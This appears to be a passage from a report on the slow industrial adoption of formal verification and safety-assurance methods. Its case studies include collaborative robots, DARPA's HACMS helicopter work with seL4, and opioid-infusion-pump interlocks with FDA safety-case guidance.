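Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, collected 216 responses to an online questionnaire between August 2017 and March 2019, more than any earlier survey of its kind. Respondents rated seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. They rated scalability, the difficulty of applying formal methods to large systems, as the toughest, followed by skills and education. They rated keeping proofs up to date as the least tough. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less in future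 rated poor tools as the toughest obstacle.

The two researchers advertised the survey on mailing lists, in LinkedIn groups and among their own contacts. They estimate that the advertisements could have reached up to 20,000 people, for a response rate of 1% to 2%. Most respondents were enthusiasts or at least insiders. Two thirds had more than three years' experience with formal methods, and 180 of the 216 had applied them in at least one field. The other 36 would be better sources on why engineers pass over formal methods, and the thousands of people who never opened the questionnaire would be better still.

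A high rating for an obstacle may also reflect where the work is hard without explaining why other practitioners never started. Experienced respondents were more likely than beginners to call the obstacles tough, probably because they had tried the methods on systems large enough to cause trouble. Yet respondents with experience of a technique also had a stronger intention to use it again, so the people who complained most were often those who planned to continue.

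Respondents also planned to use formal methods more in every named field of application. This is encouraging, but intentions are easy to state, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler suspect that some non-users liked the idea of trying something new. They note that their results agree closely with those of Austin and Parkin, who surveyed the field in the early 1990s and received 111 responses. The complaints had apparently changed little in a quarter of a century, despite better tools and faster computers.

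*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* is smaller but reached more of the people who make the decisions. It covers 31 people at nine American organisations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the FAA, which certifies civil aircraft. The three main groups of barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, which includes contracts, schedules and staff changes. The main remedies respondents suggested were more education, better integration of tools and evidence of the benefits. The survey was informal and too small to represent the industry, but it included contractors, customers and certifiers. A researcher could easily miss the barriers in the industrial environment, because a manager whose contract leaves no time to learn a tool can't benefit from it, even if it is mathematically perfect.

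### Proofs that break when the code changes

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) studied one formal method in more depth. Deductive verification uses software to help an engineer prove that code meets its specification. The researchers approached 56 people, interviewed 30 for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews.

| What interviewees brought up | Interviewees, out of 29 |
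|---|---|
| The method is worth using mainly for critical software | 22 |
| It requires a great deal of expertise | 19 |
| Automated tools are slow | 16 |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 |
| It uncovered real errors in code or specifications | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes | 12 |
| Costs are high compared with benefits | 10 |

These are counts of people who raised a subject in a fairly free conversation. The 17 who did not mention proof maintenance may have had no trouble with it, or may just have talked about something else.

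Still, maintenance looks like a serious barrier here, whereas Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents ranked it last, probably because the two studies cover different techniques. The larger survey included highly automated methods, where an engineer who changes the code can often just run the tool again. Its users of theorem proving, the technique closest to deductive verification, were among the respondents who most often called maintenance tough. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees described how a small change to a definition broke unrelated proofs. For a product that changes every week, maintenance could matter more than the effort of the first proof, and researchers who verify a demonstrator only once would not see this problem.

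Some barriers were social. One interviewee used a tool that automatically generates correct code, but several engineering teams rejected its output because it was so ugly, saying "No human would write this." Although the code had been proven correct, the engineers would have had to read and repair it for years.

The sample leans heavily towards academia. Of the 30 interviewees, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and only nine worked in industry. Seventeen had helped to develop tools that they used. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be too optimistic. However, 27 of the interviews covered projects at companies or with industrial partners, and some verification projects have clearly succeeded. For example, Amazon's cloud division has built a formally verified engine that decides who may access what.

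Eight interviewees hoped AI would take over some of the work of writing specifications and proofs. AI systems have since become much better at producing proofs that a computer can check, so the complaints about expertise and effort may already be partly out of date. Specifications are likely to remain difficult for longer, because an AI can prove that the arm's controller meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide what the arm should do when a worker reaches in to free a jammed part.

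### Accident analysis: used or unused?

Systemic accident analysis treats an accident as the result of interactions across a whole system rather than of one broken part or one careless person. By 2013, researchers had favoured it for years, but the literature suggested that investigators were not using it. For *Systemic accident analysis* (2013), Underwood and Waterson interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries, in industries including rail, aviation and shipping, about what might hinder awareness, adoption and use of these methods. They concluded that researchers should communicate their work better and make the methods fit practitioners' needs.

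Lack of awareness is a useful addition to the usual list of barriers, because investigators who have never heard of a method cannot reject it for being slow or expensive. The questionnaires on formal methods probably missed most of these people, since few would answer a survey about a subject they did not know.

STAMP is one of the best-known systemic models, and Rae and colleagues write in their manifesto that industry adopted it widely. This seems to contradict the gap that Underwood and Waterson set out to explain. The two statements are seven years apart, though, and may refer to different uses, since engineers can also apply STAMP to the hazards of a new design through STPA. The York review found STPA in three of 22 projects, but these were research projects on safety assurance, where one would expect it to be popular. Nobody seems to have counted its use across ordinary companies.

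### Desired, required and observed practice

Osborne and colleagues distinguish three aspects of safety practice, which can be used to sort these barriers. Practice as desired consists of a project's safety objectives. Practice as required consists of the processes that engineers are supposed to follow under published standards and company procedures. Practice as observed is what the engineers actually do.

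Suppose the factory owner wants the arm never to hit anybody (desired). The company's procedure tells technicians to clean and test the distance sensor at the start of every shift (required), but the night shift does this only on Mondays (observed). A manager might introduce a checklist, which could help if the technicians forget, but not if the test takes twenty minutes and they have only ten. If dust builds up within an hour, the arm would be unsafe even if the technicians followed the procedure perfectly. The gap is then between the desired and the required practice, and a checklist wouldn't close it because it would only enforce the same inadequate procedure.

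Engineers who depart from a procedure may be improving on it. Osborne and colleagues therefore compare observed practice directly with desired practice as well as with the rules, whereas an ordinary audit compares it only with the rules.

Their worked example concerns safety-critical software for a British military aircraft. The project took a set of published software safety principles as its desired practice and ARP 4754A, an aerospace standard, as one form of its required practice. The first principle calls for safety requirements that address the software's contribution to each hazard. Osborne and colleagues broke this down into measurable criteria and found that the standard fully met only one, a description of the intended operating environment. The standard also relies on documents that none of its listed activities produces, such as details of the software design. A company's own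 procedures might fill these gaps, but the published example does not cover them.

Many of the barriers from the surveys fit into this scheme.

| Where a method drops out | Barriers that practitioners report | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| People do not want it as part of good practice | They have not heard of it, or see little evidence of benefit | Trials, clearer communication |
| People want it, but no rule or contract calls for it | Regulators rarely motivate its use; contracts and schedules leave no room | Changes to standards and contracts |
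| A rule calls for it, but engineers do not carry it out | Lack of skills, slow tools, large systems, proofs that break | Training, better tools, smaller verified parts |

The middle row probably deserves more attention than it gets. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that people were motivated to use formal methods far more by private interest than by regulators, and noted that standards did not strictly require these methods even for the most critical systems. A method that depends on one engineer's enthusiasm can disappear when that engineer changes jobs. Better tools and courses, which researchers naturally think of first, would not solve this problem.

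The scheme also exposes a weakness that all the surveys share. Interviews yield practice "as disclosed", meaning what people are willing and able to report. An engineer may blame poor tools because this is more comfortable than admitting a lack of skill, and a manager may blame cost without having calculated it. Osborne and colleagues argue that studying practice as observed requires somebody to watch engineers at work for a long time, which is expensive and which they believe nobody has done for safety engineers.

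Even an honest opinion about a barrier does not measure how much that barrier limits a method's use. If 19 of 29 people mention expertise, training might double the use of the method, or it might make no difference because another obstacle remains. A company could measure the effect by training some of its teams, chosen at random, and counting how many in each group use the method a year later. None of these surveys includes such an experiment.

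### Moving a method into a company step by step

One response is to involve practitioners before the method is finished. Gorschek, Garre and colleagues described how to do this in *A Model for Technology Transfer in Practice* (2006), based on their work with two companies in Sweden. The model has seven steps:

1. Study how the company works and identify what it needs to improve.
2. Turn those needs into a research problem, with the help of the existing literature.
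3. Develop a possible solution together with the company.
4. Test it in a university laboratory.
5. Present it to practitioners and collect their objections.
6. Try it in pilot projects at the company.
7. Release it gradually, adjusting it along the way.

A problem at any step can send the researchers back to an earlier one. The fifth step takes little effort and is easy to skip, but it reveals objections that no laboratory test would find. If the developers of the code generator had shown a few pages of its output to the engineering teams early, they would have learned within an afternoon that nobody would accept it.

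The York programme, by contrast, required applicants to start from existing work. This is sensible for a funder that wants results in a year or two, but it means a team may begin around the third or fourth step, with a solution but no company yet. The technology readiness scale also encourages this, since a method can pass most of its levels before anyone asks whether a customer has the problem it solves.

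Gorschek and colleagues used the model to introduce a way of organising product requirements at ABB and at Danaher Motion Särö, which made control systems for driverless factory vehicles. Both companies tried the method in pilots, which shows that the model can work for at least that kind of method. The pilots do not show that the seven steps caused the success, because nobody compared these companies with others that skipped the steps, and the people who reported the success had taken part in it. The method was also not specifically a safety method. A development team can save time within months by improving its requirements, but it may never find out which accident a safety method prevented.

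## Case reports: verified controllers for robots and drones

CSI:Cobot, one of the York demonstrators, was based on a real version of the factory cell with the moving dummy. At a British manufacturer, a robot arm carried parts between a workbench and a spot welder while an operator worked at the same bench. A light barrier across the bench and a laser range finder near the welder could slow or stop the machines when somebody came too close. University of Sheffield engineers built a replica of the cell, and researchers from Sheffield and York set out to design a safety controller that would protect the operator with fewer complete stops.

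### Generating a safety controller

Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, generated the controller automatically from a description of the cell and its hazards. They began with an ordinary hazard analysis, which listed accidents, such as burns from welding sparks, and the situations that lead to them, such as an operator standing near the running welder. For each situation, they specified how the controller should remove the danger and when work could resume. Automatic resumption helps productivity because the operator has to reset the cell by hand after a full shutdown.

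They then described the cell as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choices whose results depend partly on chance. It has three parts:

- a set of states, each recording facts such as where the arm and the operator are and whether the welder is on;
- for each state, the actions open to the controller, the machines and the operator;
- for each action, the probability of every state that could follow.

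A policy picks one action for each state. When the operator steps into the cell, one policy might cut the power, while another might slow the arm based on the operator's distance. Each policy contains a possible controller, so designing a controller means searching for a good policy.

The search software scored the candidates on productivity, risk and nuisance to the operator, and rejected any that could leave the process stuck. These goals conflict, so the search returned a range of controllers for an engineer to choose from. The largest model had about 21,700 states, and searching it took less than a minute. A program called a model checker then proved properties of the chosen controller, for example that it returns the cell to a safe state after a detected hazard with at least a given probability. Another tool then translated the controller into program code.

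In the model, the controller raised the average probability of getting out of a dangerous situation without an accident from 87% to 97%, which would prevent about three quarters of the accidents. But in the worst situation, which a factory inspector would probably ask about first, the probability was 63% with or without the controller.

A separate comparison shows what the extra safety costs. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between rows matter.

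| Response to a person at the bench or in the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in both cases | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit the arm's force at the bench, stop if somebody enters the cell | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force at the bench, adapt speed to distance in the cell | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The third option completes 39% more work than stopping every time, which is the main argument for a more sophisticated controller. The second option seems to be the better tradeoff, since it completes 21% more work and adds very little risk.

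The researchers tested the generated code in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors a particular physical system and can exchange data with it. In each of 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked up to the welder, pausing for random periods. The controller responded correctly every time. By the 3/n bound, this rules out only failure rates above 3%, and only for that sequence of movements.

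Gleirscher and colleagues also tested a case that their model did not allow for, with two operators at once, to show the limits of their assumptions. The controller protected the operator at the bench but missed the one who walked into the cell, and the welder kept running beside him. In a real factory, a supervisor stopping by with a question would be enough to violate the assumption of a single operator.

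The probabilities in the model were best guesses, because accident data for this application were generally unavailable and the team could not collect any from the replica. The researchers argue that knowing which of two situations is more dangerous matters more than having exact numbers. That is reasonable when choosing between controllers, but because the probabilities were guesses, the 97% can't be taken as a forecast for a real factory.

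### Between the digital twin and the factory

Gleirscher and colleagues used the digital twin partly as a substitute for the physical cell. They did not evaluate the controller on the cell itself because Covid-19 restrictions kept the team out of the laboratory during a critical phase. The University of York's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots* lists both physical and virtual demonstrations among the project's results, so the team did run some of its techniques on hardware.

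The project would have faced other obstacles even without the pandemic. It used a neural network to find people and robots in camera images, and this worked less well in poor light. Existing standards did not cover the new techniques, so a manufacturer had no recognised way to show that the techniques were acceptable. Regulatory acceptance also takes longer than the project lasted.

Few demonstrators get as much help from a regulator as this one did, so a lack of contact probably doesn't explain why its controller was not in a factory by the end of the project. An official from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, joined the project's weekly meetings. According to the University of York, he recommended features that would make the digital twin more useful in real applications. In the last phase, the team worked with HSE specifically to move its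 methods towards industry.

Of the project's results, the test equipment came closest to commercial use. In the University of York's *Digital twins for safety*, project leader James Law says the team hoped to commercialise the digital twin, and the page mentions a "potential" spin-off company. He also hoped the twin would later bring some of the project's other safety tools into use. Researchers have also reused the case, for example as a case study on the University of Toronto's *CSICobot* page. None of these accounts names a factory that runs the synthesised controller.

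The regulator has since moved in a similar direction. In June 2026, HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026) announced that HSE and industry will together write practical guidance on robots that work alongside people. HSE's chief scientific adviser said that health and safety law was no barrier to these robots, but that "a fear of non-compliance" was limiting adoption. Automation Magazine's *This will create Britain’s first regulatory guidance for collaborative robotics* reports that a second stage will explore synthetic testing as an aid to regulators, which sounds close to what the digital twin did. HSE's announcement does not mention CSI:Cobot, so it is unclear whether the project influenced the plans.

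### A protection that factories did adopt

The synthesised controller switched between protections that industry already had. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots ("cobots"), describes four. The arm can stand still while a person is in the shared space, or move only when a person guides it by hand. It can adapt its speed to the person's distance, as the invented controller in the factory cell does. Or it can keep moving among people, with its power and force limited so that a collision should not injure anyone. For this last protection, the specification recommends limits for specific parts of the body, based on pain thresholds.

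These ideas did reach the market. Androsiuk (2025), in *Navigating cobot safety regulation changes*, cites industry figures showing that 54,868 cobots were installed worldwide in 2022, 31% more than the year before and 10% of all new robots. The figures do not show how many of these cobots work without a fence, or whether they injure fewer people than other robots do. They are still far stronger evidence of adoption than anything available for the synthesised controller.

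Force limits had several advantages over the synthesised controller. First, the factory owner does not have to build them. The AMRC, a manufacturing research centre at the University of Sheffield, describes cobots as robots that can operate with limited force and speed and that stop on contact with a person. The robot's manufacturer does the difficult engineering once and sells the result to thousands of customers. With CSI:Cobot's method, somebody has to model each cell, including the people in it, and remodel it when the work changes.

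Force limits are also easier to check, because a technician can let the arm press against a measuring device and compare the reading with a table. The technician doesn't need to estimate how often workers enter the cell, since the limit is supposed to protect them whenever they do. The factory owner still has to assess each application, because an arm holding a knife is dangerous at almost any force.

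The last advantage is official recognition, which took a long time to get. HSE's *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, published in 2012, examined the evidence for the force limits in a draft of the specification. The final version came out four years later. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Collaborative robot machine safety developments* predicted that much of it would move into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and the 2025 revision absorbed it. So at least 13 years passed between the draft limits and their inclusion in the main standard. A research team with a two- or three-year grant could not have waited that long, even if its method had been perfect.

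Limiting the arm's force, the method that prevailed, also protects against fewer hazards than the synthesised controller. It does not protect workers from welding sparks, which were one of the hazards in the Sheffield cell. A factory with that hazard needs either a fence or something like the synthesised controller.

### From a quadcopter to a helicopter

Boeing's engineers did apply a much more ambitious method to one of the company's own aircraft. The method came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in three 18-month phases. The programme aimed to stop attackers from taking over a vehicle through its software. This is usually called security rather than safety, but it affects safety too, because an attacker who takes over a helicopter could crash it and harm the people on board.

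In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes the programme's two vehicles. All the researchers could work on a small quadcopter with open-source software, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This was a good design for a demonstrator because the tools had to work for people who had not invented them.

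The quadcopter has two computers, one to fly it and one to communicate with the ground and run equipment such as the camera. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team deliberately made this design more complicated than a quadcopter needs so that it would represent the larger helicopter.

The method depends on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. If the kernel keeps programs apart reliably, an attacker who takes over one of them cannot reach the others. Boeing's engineers introduced it into the helicopter's mission computer in steps:

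1. They moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs on top of seL4.
2. They split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. They replaced the most critical parts, such as communication and encryption, with small new programs. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine as an untrusted part.
4. They worked out how secure the whole system was from its structure and the quality of each part.

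The first step does not improve security by itself, but it lets the engineers start with a working system and improve it piece by piece. The third can take a lot of work. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code were rewritten. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers did most of the re-engineering, using tools and components from the researchers.

Professional hackers with full access to the designs and source code tested the vehicles at the start of the programme and at the end of each phase. In the first round they took remote control of both vehicles. In the three later rounds they could not disrupt any re-engineered vehicle. DARPA also reports that a six-week attempt to hack the helicopter failed, as did an attack during a February 2017 flight with test pilots on board.

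These totals are impressive, but they don't give a failure rate. The 3/n bound requires trials that resemble real use, and hackers choose their attacks. A team that fails in six weeks might also succeed in six months. The hackers were also "friendly adversaries", as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues call them in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They reported problems so that the developers could fix them before the next round, which is a sensible way to find wrong assumptions.

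### What the proofs covered

The central proof shows that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot gain access rights the designers did not plan for, change data without permission or read another program's data. On one family of processors, researchers extended the proof of correctness from the source code to the binary code that the machine runs. An attacker who controls the helicopter's camera software can therefore affect the rest of the system only through the messages that the camera is allowed to send.

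Much of the aircraft lies outside these proofs. The theorems do not cover information leaked through the timing of operations. Cofer and colleagues assumed that their encryption was sound and left radio jamming out of scope. They also acknowledge that they had no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, because the hardware required it. Cofer's team considered this acceptable because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world.

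The argument extending the kernel proofs to the whole aircraft was informal too. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes proofs about the kernel and some of the code that connects programs, but no single theorem that the system is secure. The approach works when keeping programs apart is enough to guarantee the property the designers want. It can't show that the camera's pictures are accurate or that the mission software makes good decisions. Much the same limit would apply to a language model in a sealed virtual machine. A verified kernel could restrict what the model can reach, but it couldn't make the model's answers harmless.

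### Spreading the method

HACMS showed that engineers at a large company could use the results, which have spread more slowly to other products. DARPA reports that teams have since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions that seL4 is used in aerospace, in autonomous aviation and as a platform for connected devices, but it does not name or count the products.

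DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), a programme that developed tools for designing attack resistance into a system from the start. Another programme, PROVERS, tries to make formal methods usable by ordinary developers without intensive training. Two PROVERS companies have published accounts of their work, which describe very different experiences.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports a successful first trial at the aerospace company Collins. The company's software for coordinating several drones ran on seL4 without modification and completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real type of processor board. The simulated flight matched an earlier flight demonstration. But the software needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for this was still under development, so the team ran one part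 on seL4 and emulated the rest elsewhere.

The Collins trial corresponds to the first of Boeing's four steps. Cofer already sees some security benefits, because the virtual machine exposes only one interface to the outside. The team planned to add firewalls and other protective components in later phases, which should bring larger benefits. Collins had taken part in HACMS, but eight years after the helicopter's flight it was starting near the beginning again with a new product. Every product has its own software to take apart, so even a successful demonstration leaves a lot of work for the next product.

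The defence company BAE Systems had a harder time. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, looked for tools that engineers working on an existing set of programs might accept. The engineers had little interest in anything that required a new specification language. They had no models for many parts of the system and no written requirements for individual functions, so there was often nothing to prove the code against. One tool required seven lines of annotations to check a simple five-line loop, and several of them stated things that would be obvious to a beginner.

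The more automatic tools had the opposite problem of producing too much output. Together they reported over 160,000 possible faults, about 40,000 of them in library code that the programs used. Their results also differed. On a short test file with several known faults, two tools found nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three and the last gave 17. The tool with 17 warnings still missed a memory fault that the one with three had caught. An engineer with a deadline can't do much with results like these. Li and colleagues also left academic papers out of their search for tools, because few linked to a working tool that a company could download, and many of the links were dead.

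The difference between Boeing and BAE Systems probably has a lot to do with who had to do the verification. Boeing's engineers received a kernel that specialists had already verified and had to arrange their own software around it. BAE's engineers were looking at tools they would have had to use to verify their own code. Boeing's situation resembles buying a robot arm with built-in force limits, while BAE's resembles modelling one's own factory cell. Two companies are too few to establish this explanation, and their products and aims also differed, but it fits the complaints about expertise and effort in the surveys of practitioners.

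*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation from the Pentagon office that is drafting its strategy for formal methods, lists four obstacles to using them: difficulty fitting the tools into existing development, a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much and take too long, and a lack of policies that reward their use. Shull proposes five levels, so that a project can begin with an automatically generated description of its software and move up to full proofs only where it needs them.

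The belief about cost is hard to correct without good data. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concluded that systems based on seL4 could cost less than traditional testing. Shull mentions a 2025 assessment that found positive effects on cost, quality and schedule in one product, but his office is still collecting evidence from pilot projects and asking industry to help explain what the methods are worth. A Senate committee has directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production, which suggests that adoption is not yet routine.

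Shull also counts "over 20 successful transitions" into military programmes, which is good evidence that the method sometimes leaves the laboratory. But he doesn't say what counts as a transition or how many attempts there were. Twenty successes would be excellent from 25 attempts but poor from 500. We can't estimate the success rate from CSI:Cobot and HACMS either, because people write detailed reports about projects that produced something interesting, while a project that ended after a few meetings with a manufacturer usually goes unreported. More cases of the same kind would not help, because they would also leave out the projects that nobody wrote up.

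The Capstone projects may at least provide better measurements. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes them as joint projects with the armed services, each lasting about 24 months, that will record the cost, time and expertise needed to use formal methods on systems already in service. The potential time savings are large, because testing after a typical software upgrade can take 12 to 18 months. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for the first project, partly because it expected lower technical and cultural barriers there. That makes the Reaper a sensible place to start, but a good result on it will be a poor guide to results in a less willing organisation. Shull's schedule shows the Capstones running until 2028.

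## Case reports: infusion pumps and automated insulin delivery

Boeing's engineers could rearrange the helicopter's software because their company owned the aircraft, but a hospital buys equipment from many manufacturers, and the nurses and technicians who connect it did not build it. This makes safety harder to improve for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs, nutrients or other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. In the five years before 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths among them. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, but the numbers were high enough to attract regulators and researchers.

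### Stopping an opioid pump when breathing fails

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button on a pump, which delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine. The pump then gives no further doses on request for a set time called the lockout interval. Patients who have had too much usually fall asleep and stop pressing, which helps prevent an overdose. But a relative trying to help may press the button, or a nurse may enter the wrong drug concentration. An overdose slows the patient's breathing and can be fatal.

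Hospitals mostly rely on alarms to catch this. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, point out that staff cannot watch every patient continuously, and that many alarms are false or go unheeded. They studied an interlock, which stops the pump without waiting for a nurse. mLab's *Physiological Control Systems*, from a University of Pennsylvania laboratory, describes how it works:

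1. A pulse oximeter measures the patient's heart rate and the oxygen in the blood.
2. A program called the supervisor receives the readings and decides whether the patient is in danger.
3. If so, it sends the pump a stop signal. Otherwise the pump carries on at its programmed rate.

The drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops, so the signal has to arrive early enough. A simplified safety condition is

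t_sensor + t_supervisor + t_pump + 2 × t_network < t_limit

The left side adds up the delays in the loop, including two messages over the network. On the right, t_limit is the longest delay after the patient's oxygen crosses the threshold at which stopping the pump still prevents harm. If the oximeter needs 10 seconds, the supervisor 1, the pump 2 and each message 1, the total is 15 seconds. That is fast enough if the limit is a minute, but too slow for a patient whose limit is 12 seconds.

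Pajic and colleagues used two models to check such conditions. The first was a detailed simulation of how the drug moves through the body and affects the patient. The second was a simpler model made of timed automata (diagrams of states with clocks attached), which let a model checker examine every possible order and timing of events. According to the paper's summary on CPS-VO, an online research library, the simpler model preserves the timing of the detailed one closely enough to keep the safety analysis conservative. The summary also describes a design that remains safe when the network fails. One way to do this is for the supervisor to send the pump permission to run for a short time, instead of an order to stop. If the network goes down, the permission expires and the pump stops.

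The proof is only as reliable as the patient model that t_limit comes from. mLab names insufficient understanding of the body's response to treatment and the large differences between patients as the main challenges. The oximeter can also show a normal reading for some time after breathing has slowed dangerously if the patient is receiving extra oxygen.

The research went beyond models. King, Arney and colleagues (2010) built a working prototype with a software framework for coordinating medical devices, and Feng, King and colleagues (2014) wrote a high-level safety argument for the closed-loop system. The design was also supported by a standard, ASTM F2761, published in 2009. It describes an "integrated clinical environment" in which devices from any manufacturer connect through a network controller to a supervisor, and a data logger records what happens. AAMI, a standards body for medical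 technology, published a successor in 2019.

The American company BD sells a less ambitious interlock of this sort, for which it makes all the parts. Its Alaris system lets a hospital attach an opioid pump and a breathing monitor to the same control unit, which can pause the pump when the readings cross a limit. The main point of the ASTM standard was to connect devices from different makers, but no product seems to use its design to join a pump and a monitor in this way.

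*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes a pump with a gentler version of the interlock, built by Innovfusion in Singapore. The pump pauses when the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold, then restarts with a longer lockout interval. When the readings are normal, it can shorten or lengthen the interval according to how much pain relief the patient needs. The automatic restart is a sensible response to false alarms, because a clip that slips off a finger would otherwise leave the patient in pain until a nurse came. Innovfusion designed both the algorithm and the pump.

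Even a company that controls every part of a product may have to stop selling it for other reasons. In 2020 BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps. *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls* (Chen, 2026) links the recall to 55 injuries and one death. BD largely stopped selling the system until the FDA cleared an updated version in July 2023, so for three years most hospitals without this interlock could not have bought it.

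### A generic pump for everyone to use

The FDA's engineers had meanwhile started working on the pump's software. They set up the Generic Infusion Pump project with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland, and it published a sample hazard analysis and reference safety specifications for an opioid pump. The FDA wanted manufacturers to adapt these models and use them to verify their own products. In principle, this removes much of the burden that engineers at BAE Systems complained about, since somebody else has already written the requirements.

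Even specialists found it difficult to write the requirements correctly. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) tested whether the specification of the generic opioid pump was realizable, meaning that some program could meet all the requirements whatever inputs it received. One requirement limits the pump to a minimal flow after a serious alarm. If another required a full dose whenever the patient pressed the button, no program could meet both during an alarm. The paper's tool confirmed that five of the controller's six components were realizable. In the sixth, which manages the infusion, it found a subtle error in one requirement. A manufacturer that had copied this component would have copied the error, though an open specification gives outsiders a chance to find it.

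Researchers still use the generic pumps. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) works from the Open PCA Pump, a later reference design by Hatcliff and colleagues with a full set of realistic development documents. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) uses a published safety case for the generic pump as one of its examples, after repairing duplicate labels. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) comes closest to industry, because it refines the generic model to look for safety risks in the T34, a syringe pump used in hospitals. But this is also a research project, and no manufacturer appears to have said publicly that it built a pump from the reference models.

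Manufacturers were more willing to adopt static analysis, in which a program searches source code for errors such as writing beyond the memory set aside for a value. The FDA reported that device makers were increasingly using commercial tools for this. Unlike a reference model, these tools work on a company's existing code.

### Asking manufacturers for a safety case

Although the FDA could not make companies use its models, it could change what it asked them to submit before selling a pump. Most pumps reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking for a safety case in these submissions, and issued the final version in December 2014. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

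FDA reviewers had a practical reason to want safety cases. In *Assurance Cases*, a podcast from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Charles Weinstock explains that reviewers have about 90 days to judge more evidence than they can read. A safety case links each claim to its evidence, so reviewers can pick the important claims and check those.

The FDA guidance divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. One hazard it lists is free flow, in which gravity makes the drug run into the patient. It gives broken valves and a pump placed far above the patient as possible causes. A manufacturer might claim that its pump prevents free flow, argue that a second valve closes if the first one breaks, and support this with tests in which engineers damage the first valve and hang the pump from a high pole. The manufacturer should also make a separate argument that its list of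 hazards is complete, because controlling every hazard on the list may not protect patients from one that was left out.

In August 2010, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the FDA's view that the first assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. Richard Chapman, head of the responsible review branch, later said that preparing the cases was slowing down submissions (The Gray Sheet, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*). Industry speakers had warned at an FDA workshop that stricter requirements might reduce recalls but also delay safer designs.

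The FDA and commenters gave very different estimates of the work involved. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) estimates 112 hours per case, or $7,280. An informal survey of manufacturers found an average of 12.83 person-months, and one company reported 36. At 160 hours a month, the average is about 2,050 hours, some 18 times the FDA's figure. Another commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. The FDA replied that companies were counting work the rules already required, such as identifying hazards. That is a fair point about the legal burden, but engineers still need that time to assemble a case.

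The FDA tested the new requirement on 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer reviewers' questions, but more pumps gained clearance, companies withdrew fewer submissions, and review times did not change significantly. These results are encouraging for the review process, although the FDA gives no figures. Companies that found the safety case too difficult may also have held back their weaker products, which could explain part of the improvement.

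The method has lasted, and the FDA has kept its final 2014 guidance in force, attaching a note in 2023 about newer rules for software. *MedTech Spectrum's From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms* is by an engineer who had to write a pump safety case for an FDA submission in 2017 and at first could not see what it would add to the existing design documents and test reports.

### Did the pumps become safer?

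If safety cases had prevented many serious design faults, recalls should eventually have fallen. The FDA classifies a recall as Class I, the most serious class, when the product could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm or death. The figures for the earlier period come from an FDA text reprinted in Pharma IQ's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, and the later figures come from the list in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle*.

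| Period | Pumps included | All recalls | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2009 | Infusion pumps of several types | 87 | 14 |
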